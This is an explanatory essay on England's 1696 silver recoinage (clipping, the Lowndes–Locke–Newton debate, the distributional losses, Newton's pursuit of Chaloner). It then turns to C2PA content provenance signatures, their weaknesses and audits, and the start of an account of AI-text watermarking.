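Machine-made coins were rounder and more even than hammered ones, but the main defence against clipping was a pattern on the rim. An older method of marking the rim used an engraved collar around the blank, but it was slow, often broke the dies and did not work on thin coins. Blondeau kept his own method secret. It probably resembled a machine that the French engineer Jean Castaing built a few years later. The operator laid a blank flat between two steel bars, each engraved with half of the pattern. One bar was fixed, and a handle slid the other along, rolling the blank between them. After half a turn, the two bars had marked the whole rim. According to an eighteenth-century account, the machine marked 20,000 coins a day.

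Milled crowns and half-crowns had the Latin for "an ornament and a safeguard" around the rim, and milled shillings had ridges. Anyone who shaved the edge cut away part of the pattern, so a person without scales could see the damage. But an intact edge was evidence only that nobody had cut the coin since it was made. It did not prove who had made the coin or what metal it contained.

### Good coins alongside bad ones

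Clippers mostly left the milled coins alone, but the Mint did not withdraw the hammered ones, and a clipped shilling still counted as twelve pence. As Gresham's law predicts, people spent the clipped coins and hoarded, melted or exported the milled ones.

The Mint struck about £3.3 million of silver in the 35 years before 1696. In 1695 William Lowndes, the Secretary to the Treasury, made an informed guess that the unclipped coins still in the country, both hammered and milled, came to about £1.6 million. If he was about right, more than half of the milled silver had gone.

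*The Economic Crisis of the 1690s in England* (Waddell, 2022) connects the rapid clipping of those years with the war against France that began in 1689. The government needed silver to pay and feed troops on the Continent, and clippers could supply it. The Mint's estimate of the missing silver rose from about 15 percent in 1688 to about 40 percent by late 1694. William Stout, a Lancaster shopkeeper who went to London for stock in 1693, found traders reluctant to name a price until they knew what kind of money he would pay in.

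Forgers copied the milled coins by casting them in moulds or striking them from false dies, and some learned to reproduce the edge. By 1696 perhaps one coin in ten was counterfeit.

The new edge had therefore protected the new coins from clipping without improving the money people used. To improve that money, the government had to call in the hammered coins and decide how much silver to put in their replacements.

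### The debate of 1695

Lowndes set out the Treasury's plan in *A Report Containing an Essay for the Amendment of the Silver Coins* (1695). He proposed melting the substandard coins, reminting them at full weight and raising the official value of silver coin by a quarter, so a crown would count as 6s. 3d. (six shillings and threepence) instead of 5s. The Treasury had also asked him how to supply enough coin for taxes and trade while the Mint did the work, which later proved the harder problem.

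His main argument was that raising the crown's face value from 5s. to 6s. 3d. would remove the profit from melting it. The Mint turned an ounce of silver into 5s. 2d. of coin, but an ounce of bullion (uncoined metal) was selling for 6s. 5d. At that price the silver in a crown was worth about 6s. 2½d., so anyone who melted one would gain 14½d.

Lowndes thought there was £4 million of clipped money in circulation, at half its proper weight. Its silver would make only £2 million of new coin at the old standard, but £2.5 million at the higher face values he proposed. Raising the values would therefore also reduce the shortfall the public had to cover by £500,000.

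The philosopher John Locke replied in *Further Considerations Concerning Raising the Value of Money* (1695). He argued that an ounce of silver could not be worth more than another ounce. He thought bullion cost 6s. 5d. only because people were paying for it in clipped shillings, and that the price would fall back once they paid in full-weight ones. He expected prices to rise in proportion if the coin's face value was raised, so that landlords and lenders would lose a fifth of what they were owed. He also asked why, if a higher face value made money more plentiful, the increase should stop at a quarter.

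Locke wanted clipped coins to pass by weight immediately. He expected this to make them so inconvenient to use that their owners would gradually bring them to the Mint, while hoarders of good coin would have no reason to wait for a better price. He opposed compensating the owners of clipped coins, partly because he thought bankers held most of them and had already profited from them.

He also saw that compensation could encourage more clipping. A new crown contained enough silver for two half-weight crowns. As long as tax collectors accepted clipped crowns at their face value of 5s., a coiner could melt one new crown, make two that looked old and clipped, and pay 10s. of tax with them. Locke wrote to friends in February 1696 that silver in England was likely to "run a perpetuall circle of torment" between the Mint and the coiners.

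Isaac Newton, then a professor at Cambridge, also advised the government. According to the University of Oxford's *Recoinage Theories*, he largely agreed with Lowndes, but wanted to make the coins a fifth lighter instead of raising their face value. Either change would have cut the silver in each shilling of face value by a fifth, since Lowndes's plan raised a full-weight crown from 5s. to 6s. 3d. Newton also wanted to withdraw the clipped coins in stages, by denomination and age, and to have a board control prices until the war ended.

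The Newton Project's undated *Proposals touching the Amendment of the English coins* contains a different plan of Newton's, under which new coins would first pass for more than their metal was worth and then be lowered to that value. A full-weight half-crown contained about half an ounce of silver, so two that had each lost half their weight would make one new half-ounce piece. The old pair had passed for 5s. Newton would have let the new piece pass for as much as 4s. 6d., then lowered its value by a penny or twopence every year or half-year until it reached 2s. 6d. At twopence every half-year, this would take six years.

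The person who brought in the old coins would lose sixpence at once. Whoever held the new piece at each later reduction in its value would lose twopence, for a further two shillings in total. Newton preferred this to having the king bear the whole nation's loss. He admitted that forgers would be tempted while the piece was worth more than its silver. People would also have hurried to spend it just before each reduction, a problem he did not discuss.

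### Whether dogma defeated sense

Parliament kept the old standard. Economic historians from the 1930s onwards mostly thought this a mistake and blamed Locke for it. In their view, Locke was too rigid, and he caused a depression by persuading Parliament to reject a sensible devaluation. Birnie, in *Money, Banking, Public Finance*, calls Lowndes's proposal to devalue wise.

Kleer (2001), in *Reappraising Locke's case against "raising the coin"*, argues that Lowndes never made the case that later economists admired, which was that prices had already risen and devaluation would prevent them from falling. Lowndes said that raising the coin would leave prices unchanged. Most of his argument was about melting, and on that subject Locke made the better prediction. Bullion sold for about 6s. 5d. an ounce in December 1695, and for about 5s. 2d. in July 1696, after clipped coins had lost their official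 value.

Locke's explanation for the rising price of silver bullion was weaker than his prediction. If the price had depended only on how much silver the coins contained, it would have roughly doubled as they lost half their weight, but it rose by less than a quarter. Kleer thinks the real cause was fear that Parliament would cancel the clipped money. From late 1694, this fear led people to move into guineas, gold coins with milled edges, whose price rose from about 22s. to nearly 30s. Merchants could then ship silver abroad, buy gold with it and have the Mint coin the gold into guineas. Kleer estimates that a round trip returned as much as 24 percent in mid-1695, and merchants bid up the price of silver to take part.

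Kleer also doubts that Lowndes believed his own report. In January 1695 Lowndes had privately criticised a very similar plan because it hid the loss in the coin's inflated value. The published report may have been a bid for votes, since devaluation would have pleased bankers with influence in the Commons.

In *Money, Politics and Power*, Kleer argues that the whole debate was cover for a fight between the Bank of England and a proposed rival, the National Land Bank, over who would lend to the government. He says for several months the administration itself pressed to devalue. He also admits that he had to guess at much of what happened in private, so his account of motives is less secure than his account of prices.

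The book relies on the historian Patrick Kelly's finding that Locke opposed the plan the government finally chose and that only Newton supported it. This seems to conflict with Parliament's decision to keep the coins' full weight, which Locke wanted and Newton did not. Kelly was probably referring to the method, since the government withdrew the old coins in stages, whereas Locke wanted them to stay in use, valued by weight.

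Kleer accepts some criticism of Locke, agreeing that higher face values would probably have eased the shortage of coin for the first few months. But Locke foresaw the shortage, and he worked with two friends in the Commons to let clipped coins keep circulating by weight during the recoinage.

### The timetable of 1696

On 19 December 1695 the king proclaimed a series of dates after which various old coins would no longer be lawful payment. Shopkeepers began refusing old coins before those dates. Waddell quotes a letter of 7 January from Devon, which reported that the poor were close to starving in many places and that several people had been murdered in market towns over the coinage.

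Parliament passed the recoinage Act later that month. According to the World Gold Council's *Act for Remedying the Ill State of the Coin of the Kingdom*, it in effect extended the proclamation's deadlines. Modern accounts give different dates for the new deadlines. Narron and Skeie's *The "Not So Great" Re‑Coinage of 1696* (2013) states that clipped coin stopped being legal tender on 4 May and that the government accepted it for taxes until 24 June. Newton and the Mint's *The Great Recoinage* gives a deadline of July for handing in hammered money.

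The *Act for remedying the Ill State of the Coin of the Kingdome*, on British History Online, set separate deadlines for tax collectors and the Exchequer, a distinction both accounts omit. Tax collectors had to take clipped silver at face value only before 4 May. The Exchequer, the royal treasury at Westminster, would take it until 24 June from the collectors, from people lending to the government and from anyone else with a payment to make there. The extra seven weeks were therefore of little use to a farmer who paid his tax to a local collector.

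Exchequer officials had to count and weigh the clipped money, record both figures in a book that anyone concerned could inspect free of charge, and melt it into ingots for the Mint. The public would cover the difference. Collectors had to accept coins of poor silver and could refuse only those that were evidently copper or plated base metal, so the state knowingly bought many forgeries along with the clipped coins.

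The Act also required owners of unclipped hammered coins to punch a hole through the middle of each, without removing any silver, before 10 February or before spending it. After that date, an unclipped hammered coin could circulate only if it had a hole. If a punched coin was later found to be clipped, nobody was allowed to pay with it or accept it. People could punch their own coins because punching a clipped one only made it unusable. The rule made later clipping visible on old coins too, without new machinery.

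Producing the replacement coins was harder. While clipped money was still current, people melted or exported much of the new coin soon after the Mint issued it. By mid-May the Mint had coined less than £400,000, under 6 percent of what it and its branches eventually produced. Narron and Skeie say that about 15 percent of the silver coin needed for the exchange was ready. They contrast this with the launch of the euro, for which central banks stockpiled roughly 350 coins per person.

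The supply of other good money was also shrinking. The price of a guinea fell from 29s. 6d. in February to 22s. in April, so anyone who had moved into gold lost about a quarter of its value in shillings. After large imports of gold at high prices, Parliament had suspended the Mint's duty to coin it for the rest of the year. To draw in more silver, Parliament offered free assays to people who brought in household plate for coining.

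On 4 May depositors went to the Bank of England, then two years old, and demanded new silver. By 6 May the Bank had to put off payments. According to Narron and Skeie, it could not resume them until October, with the help of a Dutch loan. Waddell found that a week after the run began, the directors could offer depositors only tally sticks, notched pieces of wood that recorded debts owed by the government. By the winter, people who exchanged paper money for cash were losing almost a quarter of its value.

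Prices dropped too. Kleer cites an index of 22 non-agricultural goods that fell from 113.8 in April to 104 in June. Employers who could not find coin for wages dismissed their workers. Tradesmen in Manchester said they could no longer employ the families who depended on them, by their estimate 40,000 people. Parliament returned in October and proposed that all hammered silver, clipped or not, should pass only by weight. Waddell thinks this prolonged the disruption. London was over the worst by August 1696, but some other places did not recover until the spring or summer of 1697.

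The recoinage was one of several causes of this misery. French privateers had been damaging trade since 1689, taxes had risen steeply and bad harvests had made food expensive. Still, the collapse came within days of the May deadline, and people all over the country blamed the lack of usable money at the time.

The government set up temporary mints at Bristol, Exeter, Norwich, York and Chester to get coin to the provinces. They were expensive and hard to supervise, and the Corporation of Moneyers refused to train coiners outside London. The recoinage took until 1699. Newton and the Mint gives a total of £6.8 million in silver, a quarter of it from these country mints. Another common figure, £5.1 million, is three-quarters of that total, so it is almost certainly the output of the London Mint alone.

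### Who bore the loss

Suppose four people each held £100 of clipped silver at half its proper weight. The amount each received for it depended on when and where they could pay it out.

| What the holder did | Approximate value received |
|---|---|
| Paid it in taxes before 4 May | £100 |
| Lent it to the government at the Exchequer before 24 June | £100, as a debt to be repaid |
| Paid it in taxes by weight later in 1696, at 5s. 8d. an ounce | £55 |
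| Spent it after 4 May with a trader who allowed the Mint's price for the silver | £50 |

Many people did worse than the last row shows, because many traders gave less than the silver was worth or refused old coin altogether. Waddell explains that working people were the most likely to be in this position. They rarely had a tax bill or a loan that let them pass on clipped money at face value, and they needed to buy food within days of being paid. A Somerset spinner known as Goody Thorne earned one old shilling for about two days' work, but it was worth only fourpence. She went in tears to Mary Clarke, who had a country house in the area.

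Merchants and bankers were better placed because they had large payments to make to the state. Locke complained that a public fund to cover the loss would take money from the country to enrich people who had already profited from its bad coin. He was not neutral, since he sympathised with the landed gentry who paid the heaviest war taxes, but on this point the law worked much as he had feared.

The recoinage cost about £2.7 million, compared with the £2 million loss on clipped silver that Lowndes had expected. The government's total tax revenue at the time was between £3 million and a little over £5 million a year. Parliament raised part of the money through a new tax on houses, which increased with the number of windows and lasted until 1851. Householders therefore helped pay for coins that other people had handed in at full value, while a labourer who had accepted fourpence for his shilling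 in May got nothing back.

John Craig, a historian of the Mint and its former deputy master, called the recoinage "a social crime". The University of Oxford contrasts this with the historian Stefan Eich's view that fixing the silver standard provided stability when value was very uncertain. Both may be right, because most of the people who gained from a stable standard were not those who went hungry in 1696.

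### Newton and William Chaloner

Newton arrived at the Mint in the spring of 1696, after the recoinage had begun. He was Warden, the officer who had to pursue coiners. Thomas Neale was Master, though Narron and Skeie give Newton that title. Newton became Master only at the end of 1699.

His best-known opponent was William Chaloner, once an apprentice to a Birmingham nail maker. Chaloner forged French pistoles, English guineas and, in 1695, the Bank of England's new £100 notes. When the Bank traced the paper to him, he gave up his stock, informed on others and collected a £200 reward. He also wrote pamphlets recommending improvements to the coinage, including a deeper stamp and a groove along the edge, and he accused the Mint's staff of making false guineas. He hoped Parliament would give him a position there.

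In May 1697 one of Chaloner's associates told magistrates about a workshop at Egham in Surrey for forging milled coins. Newton heard of it by accident three months later. He had Chaloner arrested, but Chaloner paid a key witness £20 to go to Scotland, and the case collapsed. Newton then built a network of informers and took statements from Chaloner's old contacts. In 1698, after a fellow coiner exposed a scheme to forge lottery tickets, Newton had Chaloner imprisoned again. A court convicted Chaloner of high treason in March 1699, and he was hanged at Tyburn later that month.

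That conviction took Newton more than eighteen months and depended on accomplices willing to talk. Prosecutions alone probably could not have cleaned up the coinage. Clippers had faced the death penalty long before 1696, yet clipping had become more common. Clipping ended when hammered silver went out of use, because nobody could then take metal from a coin without leaving a visible gap in its edge. The edge gave much less protection against a forger as skilled as Chaloner. Parliament was still tightening the law with the *Coin (No. 2) Act 1697*, which covered both counterfeiting and clipping.

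### Why the silver left again

The new coins were whole and hard to clip, but they began to disappear, as earlier milled coins had. Locke had been right that people would not pay 6s. 5d. in good money for an ounce of silver, but he had treated gold as irrelevant, and gold now drew the silver away.

A rough comparison from Kleer's figures puts an ounce of pure gold at about 15.0 ounces of pure silver in Amsterdam and, with the guinea at 22s., about 15.9 ounces of silver in coin in England. A London merchant who owed money in Amsterdam could therefore pay about 6 percent more of the debt with £100 in silver than with £100 in gold, while a merchant bringing metal home gained by choosing gold. Neither needed to make a special round trip to profit, because they could choose the better metal for a payment they were making anyway. It was illegal to melt or export English coin, but Lowndes had complained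 in 1695 that goldsmiths and other traders knew how to get molten silver out of the country.

In 1717 the government cut the guinea to 21s. This lowered the English ratio of gold to silver prices to about 15.2, which still favoured exporting silver. Gold increasingly served as the country's standard, and good silver coin remained scarce.

Lowndes's plan probably would not have kept silver in England for long. It would have reduced the silver in each shilling by a fifth, but Kleer says that everyone expected the price of guineas to settle a quarter higher. A guinea at 27s. 6d. in lighter shillings would have been worth the same amount of silver as one at 22s. in heavy shillings, so merchants would have had the same reason to export silver.

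Parliament finally solved the problem in 1816 by turning silver coins into tokens, worth more as money than as metal. The Mint began making 66 shillings from a pound of silver instead of 62, so melting them became profitable only when silver rose above 5s. 6d. an ounce, up from 5s. 2d.

Lowering the silver content would not have been enough by itself, so the government also kept control of issuing silver coins. If anyone could have exchanged bullion for the same weight of new shillings, people would have done so for profit until the extra coins pushed up the price of silver and the margin disappeared. The government also made silver legal tender only for sums up to 40s., so a debtor could not make a creditor accept a large payment in token coins. Gold coins, which contained their full value in metal, set the standard.

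Tokens brought back a danger Newton had pointed out in his own scheme, that forgers could profit even when they used good silver. With silver at 5s. 2d. an ounce, they could gain about 6 percent on each shilling, less the cost of making it. The margin had to be wide enough to discourage melting but too narrow to reward careful forgery, and the Mint still needed machinery that forgers could not easily match.

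Bank credit replaced silver in many larger payments. It had been a poor substitute in 1696, when the Bank's notes lost value as people lost confidence in the Bank. Some private credit did work then, and the Duke of Beaufort had to settle a dinner bill by writing his name in a book. By 1816, banknotes and bills were an ordinary part of trade, and people used silver mainly for small change. A shilling passed at twelve pence because the government limited the supply and accepted it at that value. Its users relied on the issuer, as customers had once relied on the shopkeeper who issued a lead token.

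## Signed records of where a file came from

A digital signature, like a token shilling, is only as trustworthy as its issuer. The leading standard for signing media is Content Credentials, which attaches a signed provenance record to a file. It comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), in which Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon take part. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces the coalition to two earlier projects, one from Adobe and one from the BBC and Microsoft.

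### One photograph from camera to reader

Suppose a news photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports the standard. The camera makes the record in four steps:

1. **Hash.** The camera puts the picture's data through a formula that produces a short string of characters, called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one pixel gives a completely different one.
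2. **Assertions.** The camera lists statements about the picture, which the standard calls assertions. Two are compulsory: the hash, and the actions that produced the file, such as "created". Others can give the time, the place and the model of camera.
3. **Signature.** The camera signs the list with a private key, which is a secret number stored inside it. Anyone can use a matching public key to check the signature, but nobody can work out the private key from the public one.
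4. **Certificate.** The camera attaches a certificate, in which an organisation called a certificate authority vouches for the owner of the public key.

If the camera is online, a separate timestamp authority can also sign the time. Without a timestamp, the record stops being valid when the certificate expires. A photographer who was offline can add a timestamp later, as long as the certificate hasn't expired.

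At the newspaper, an editor crops and brightens the picture. The new file no longer matches the camera's hash, so the editing software makes a second record with a new hash, a list of the edits and its own signature. It also checks the camera's record and keeps it, along with the result of the check, as an "ingredient" of the new one. A picture assembled from two photographs would have both as ingredients, and a prompt typed into an AI image generator can also be an ingredient.

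A reader's checking software then calculates the hash of the file and compares it with the one in the latest record. It also checks the signature and looks for the certificate authority on C2PA's trust list. Anyone can make a certificate with a newspaper's name on it, so a signature does little to show who signed the file without this last check. C2PA (2025) says it introduced an official list in 2024 and now admits certificate authorities through a conformance programme, which also covers the makers of cameras and software. Applicants sign a legal agreement and submit evidence that they meet the rules.

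### What a valid record proves

A valid record proves that somebody with access to the signer's key signed the file and that nobody has changed the protected parts since. A milled edge similarly reveals when someone has clipped a coin, but a hash exposes every change to the data it covers, including additions such as an extra pixel.

Neither half proves that the picture is true. C2PA warns that its records carry no judgement about whether the information in them is true. Our photographer could have paid actors to wade down the street. A stranger could post her picture two years later with the caption "this morning". A caption on a web page is outside the signed file, so only people who opened the record would see that the date was wrong. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) adds that checking a signature cannot reveal events that nobody recorded. If the software that shortened the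 clip of the mayor had not logged the cut, a valid signature on the short version would not show that words were missing.

A signing camera can prove what light reached its sensor, but viewers still have to judge what was in front of the lens. Someone can display a generated picture on a good monitor and photograph it with a signing camera. Every check will succeed, because nobody has stolen a key or altered any data, and the camera did capture that light at that time. An expert examining the image might notice a reflection or the monitor's pixel grid, but the signature doesn't help with that.

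### Why records go missing

The record is normally stored inside the file as metadata, information kept next to the picture data. A screenshot copies the picture but not the metadata, and many platforms discard the metadata when they make a smaller copy of each upload. C2PA acknowledges that its design doesn't protect against someone removing the whole record. A file with no record may therefore have lost it or never had one.

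The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video to eight large platforms, and all of them removed the marker that disclosed how it was made. Only YouTube added a warning, and viewers had to open the description to find it.

Later audits found more labels. In 2025 Indicator, a publication about online deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them. It ran a second audit in March 2026. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues made 17 images and videos with ten AI tools and uploaded them to four platforms that September. Free checking tools could find signals in 15 of the files, and the platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61 percent.

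| Platform | Labelled in Indicator's second audit | Labelled in the audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |

Instagram has probably improved, but 82 percent is not a reliable estimate of its usual rate, because the second set of figures comes from very few files made with a different mix of tools. The choice of tool matters because platforms do not read every company's signals. Pinterest picked up OpenAI's C2PA records but not Google's, according to IPTC, which sets technical standards for news media.

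A platform can also label a post without preserving its record. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts, most of the original signals were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own checking tools could still detect. Only TikTok consistently wrote its label into the file, where it could survive a download and a second upload.

All of these auditors uploaded generated files, so their results show how often platforms warn people about AI. They didn't test how often platforms tell readers that a photograph came from a signing camera, which a newsroom with genuine pictures needs platforms to do.

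### Finding a lost record

A company that signs a file can keep a copy of the record in a database and hide a reference number in the picture as a watermark. The watermark is part of the picture, so it may survive when the metadata does not, and software that reads the number can look up the record. The company can also store a fingerprint with the record, which doesn't require hiding anything in the picture. A fingerprint is a looser kind of hash that stays the same after small changes such as compression, so a checker can calculate the picture's fingerprint and search for a match.

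In a Microsoft study, *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) worked out what a checker could conclude from all three methods together. They assumed a company had generated and signed the file in a secure data centre, and allowed for attacks and errors afterwards. This gave 60 combinations of results, 20 of which deserved high confidence. In 16 of those, the file still had a valid, matching record, and in the other four, a watermark led to a matching stored record.

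| What the checker finds | Confidence |
|---|---|
| A valid attached record that matches the file | High |
| A watermark leading to a stored record that matches the file exactly | High |
| A watermark leading to a stored record that does not match the file | Low |
| Only a matching fingerprint | Lowest |
| None of these | None |

These are counts of possible results, so they don't mean that a third of pictures would pass. The researchers expect most files to fall in the last row until many more people use the standard.

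The watermark route is limited because it requires an exact match. If a platform drops the record and also compresses the picture, the watermark may still lead to the stored record, but the hashes will differ. Hashes alone cannot show whether harmless compression or an edit that changed the meaning caused the difference. Fingerprints are even weaker evidence because two different pictures can share one, and a small but important edit may leave it unchanged, so a person has to compare the pictures. Young and colleagues would generally show the public only high-confidence results and leave the rest to forensic investigators.

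The study finds less reason for confidence in cameras and computers than in data centres. The owner of a PC can usually alter any program on it, including the one that writes the record. Phones are easier to secure, because Android and iOS can detect tampering with the operating system. The study concludes that a conventional offline device cannot support high confidence in a file's origin unless its maker builds in a secure enclave, a protected part of the hardware that other programs can't alter. This is a problem for journalism, because genuine news pictures are taken on cameras and phones, often in places with no internet connection. Since version 2.3 of the standard, a certificate can state how secure the signing device was, but platforms have not agreed on how to show this to users.

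Microsoft helped to found C2PA and has an interest in its success, which makes these admissions more credible.

### Valid marks that mislead

An attacker can mislead people without breaking a signature. Suppose someone photographs an official taking an envelope of cash. A friend of the official opens the picture in an AI editing tool, removes a speck of dust and posts the result. The tool adds a signed record that correctly lists an AI edit. If a platform shows only a two-word AI label instead of the full record, viewers may dismiss a genuine photograph as generated, and the official can cite the label to support his claim that it is fake.

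Young and colleagues call this a reversal attack and propose showing viewers more of the record. A thumbnail of the original and an outline of the edited area would let viewers see that the edit removed only the dust. Platforms often show much less. In February 2026 the Microsoft team posted one signed, AI-generated image on several platforms. LinkedIn displayed the Content Credentials symbol automatically. In the team's examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, an AI label appeared only after the user had chosen to add one.

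An attacker can also do the reverse and pass off a generated picture as a photograph, by stripping its record and watermark, adding an assertion that a camera took it, and signing it with a stolen certificate. Checking software will accept the picture until somebody discovers the theft and withdraws the certificate. Anyone can alter unsigned metadata without a stolen certificate, for example by changing the date on a real photograph of an old disaster to make it look new. A platform that displays signed and unsigned details in the same way makes them look equally trustworthy.

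### Nikon's withdrawn certificates

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs. On 4 September it confirmed a fault. Adam Horshack, a photographer, had found a way to make the camera sign an image it had not taken. He later obtained a valid signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane.

Nikon suspended the service and told registered users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued. Photographers who had done nothing wrong lost the proof attached to their pictures. Similarly, a mint that lost control of its dies would have to disown all its coins, because it could not tell by the stamp which ones its own workers had struck.

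The withdrawal was also hard to enforce. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that a camera kept its certificate until the owner connected it to Nikon's online service, so an owner who never connected it could keep signing images. Verification tools did not normally check whether a maker had withdrawn a certificate. When Horshack turned that check on, his images correctly failed verification.

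The problem remained months later, when Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues tested an AI image that carried a Nikon signature (*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, 2026). Adobe's Inspect tool reported the signature as valid, the Verifieddit tool reported it as invalid, and neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

Camera makers had faced a similar problem before. According to DIYPhotography's *What is Content Authenticity in photos, and why does it matter?*, the Russian security firm ElcomSoft broke an earlier Canon system in 2010 and a Nikon one in 2011. C2PA has an advantage over a single maker's scheme because other companies' certificates remain valid when one maker's fail, but this helps only if the checking tools keep track of which certificates have failed.

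Golaszewski and colleagues found other weaknesses in the standard. They replaced the trusted timestamp on a signed image, and checking tools displayed the new date with no warning. An image from a trial by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the checks in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. C2PA says its conformance programme assures that products follow the rules, but the researchers say it relies largely on makers' own reports and does not examine their source code.

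They conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. C2PA adopted some of their suggestions in version 2.3, in January 2026, but version 2.4, in April, addressed none of the rest. Their conclusion seems right for legal evidence, where an opponent may have money and a motive to forge, but it is harsher than necessary for everyday news. A reader who wants to know whether a picture came from a particular newspaper is better off with a signature that takes skill to fake than with a logo that anyone can copy, as long as the checking tool doesn't present the signature as proof.

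### Cameras, phones and a government trial

Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera with Content Credentials in October 2023. In May 2026, Canon began offering news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa a system for managing certificates, adding timestamps and checking a picture's history (Canon, 2026). It works with the EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II. Google's Pixel 10 phones also support Content Credentials, Adobe has built them into its editing software, and several AI image generators attach records to their output. Laws in the EU and California are adding pressure on other companies to mark or sign content.

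In September 2026, Apple (2026) announced Apple Reference Image for the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. When the user selects a special mode, the camera signs the data from its sensor, and Apple's servers develop that data into a reference picture that the company says nobody can alter. The phone keeps this picture next to the ordinary photograph so that viewers can compare the two and see what any edits changed, whereas a C2PA record lists the edits. This would help against the trick with the speck of dust, but not against a photograph of a screen.

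The feature is optional. Apple did not offer it in China at launch, citing regulation, and people in the EU could view reference images but not take them with the new phones. Other companies' apps can display the images on Apple's operating systems. Apple didn't mention C2PA in its announcement, so a newsroom may need separate procedures for Canon and iPhone pictures. Apple also said it would add SynthID, Google's watermark, to most AI-edited images later in the year.

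Public bodies are starting to sign what they publish. On 6 October 2026 the British government announced that it would try signing some of its digital content over the following weeks. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* invites the public, journalists and fact-checkers to confirm that an item came from government by running it through a free tool. It suggests Adobe's Inspect, the tool that accepted the revoked Nikon certificate.

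A trial this small can help someone who doubts a real announcement and knows where to check it. It does little to expose a fake, because as long as departments sign only some of their videos, a missing record doesn't distinguish a forged video from a genuine unsigned one. The page also promises that people can check whether anyone has changed an item "in a misleading way", but the technology can't determine that. A hash that doesn't match shows only that the data changed, and a person has to judge whether the change was misleading.

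### Anonymous witnesses and old phones

Someone who films soldiers beating a prisoner wants viewers to believe the video but may not want the army to know who filmed it. A signed record of the time, place and phone model would narrow the army's search for that person. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025) describes a tension between verifying content and protecting vulnerable creators and journalists.

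The standard lets people limit what a file reveals about them. Using it is voluntary. The basic signature comes from a device or program. Adding a person's name requires a separate statement, which the *Identity Assertion* specification treats as a signal independent of the tool's. Makers can also put the location in a part of the file that the hash doesn't cover, so somebody can delete it later without breaking the signature.

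Some of these protections make the record less reliable. The Pixel 10 Pro leaves the location uncovered in this way, and Golaszewski and colleagues changed it in a signed photograph. A checking tool that had met C2PA's requirements displayed the false location without detecting the change. The standard also makes checking for withdrawn certificates optional to protect privacy, because asking the issuer about a certificate can reveal that somebody is examining a file. That choice helped the revoked Nikon signature pass. Golaszewski and colleagues think C2PA could have had both privacy and security. They suggest extra signatures to cover deletions, and lists of withdrawn certificates that people can download without revealing which one they are checking.

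Leaving a person's name out of a file's signed record does not guarantee anonymity. Nikon's customers had to register with its online service to get certificates for their cameras. If a company keeps a list of which customer received which certificate, a government could order the company to hand over the list. Kaye and Dixon argue that whether the standard protects privacy will depend on such choices by the companies that adopt it, as well as on its text.

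The second objection concerns people who have no approved tools. In 2025 WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, published the article *Tomorrow's Great Digital Divide*, about content with and without provenance. Young and colleagues cite it when they discuss citizens who film atrocities without such tools. Apple's feature needs a phone that costs at least $1,199 in the United States, and protesters in China could not use it at launch.

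The harm to these people could grow as the standard spreads. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 news pictures are genuine, 100 are fake and no fake has a valid record. If 5 percent of the genuine pictures have a record, 855 lack one, and an unsigned picture has about a 10 percent chance of being fake. If 95 percent have one, only 45 lack one, and the chance rises to about 69 percent. A reasonable viewer now has grounds to doubt the witness with an old phone, though she has done nothing differently. In 1696 a holder of good hammered silver could make it current again by punching a hole in it, but a witness cannot go back and sign a recording at the moment she made it.

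Young and colleagues want the industry to teach people that genuine media may lack a signed record, and to make secure signing available on more devices, including in places with poor internet access. Education can stop viewers from treating every unsigned picture as fake, but it can't change the proportion of unsigned pictures that are fake.

C2PA's design does offer such witnesses another option, because an organisation can add a new record to a file that has none. People can then trust the file as far as they trust that organisation. A newsroom could question the witness, compare her video with satellite pictures of the street, and publish it under its own signature without naming her. Its record would not prove when she filmed the video or with what device, and viewers would be relying on the newsroom's checks. For a witness in hiding, that may be better than a signature from her own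 phone, if she can find a newsroom willing to look at her video.

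## Watermarks and detectors for generated content

Elizabeth I's officers stamped a greyhound on the worst of the base coins so that people would stop mistaking them for better money. A watermark does much the same for AI output. Unlike a newspaper's signature, which marks good content, a watermark marks content that was cheap to make. Such content can still be accurate, as in the case of a correct weather bulletin.

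A watermark has to be hard to remove as well as hard to forge, because a student who hands in a generated essay, unlike a newspaper that signs its articles, hopes nobody will find the mark. The officers could also stamp coins already in circulation. Nobody can do that with text, so the company running the AI model has to add the watermark while the model is writing, and not every company does.

Finding no watermark doesn't prove that a person wrote the text. It may have come from a model that adds no watermark, or someone may have rewritten watermarked text until the mark was lost. Suppose 240 of 1,000 web pages contain AI text, close to the share Visokay and colleagues estimated, and a detector finds a watermark on half of those. Of the 880 pages with no watermark found, 120 contain AI text, so the chance that such a page contains AI text is about 14 percent, down from 24 percent. This helps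 in estimating totals but can't show whether a particular page contains AI text.

### The green-list scheme

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Text watermarks steer that random pick.

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a scheme that later researchers have often used for comparison. It has four steps:

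1. Software turns the previous token into a number and uses that number to start a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list.
3. The software raises the probability of every green token and picks the next token.
4. Later, a detector with the same generator rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens.

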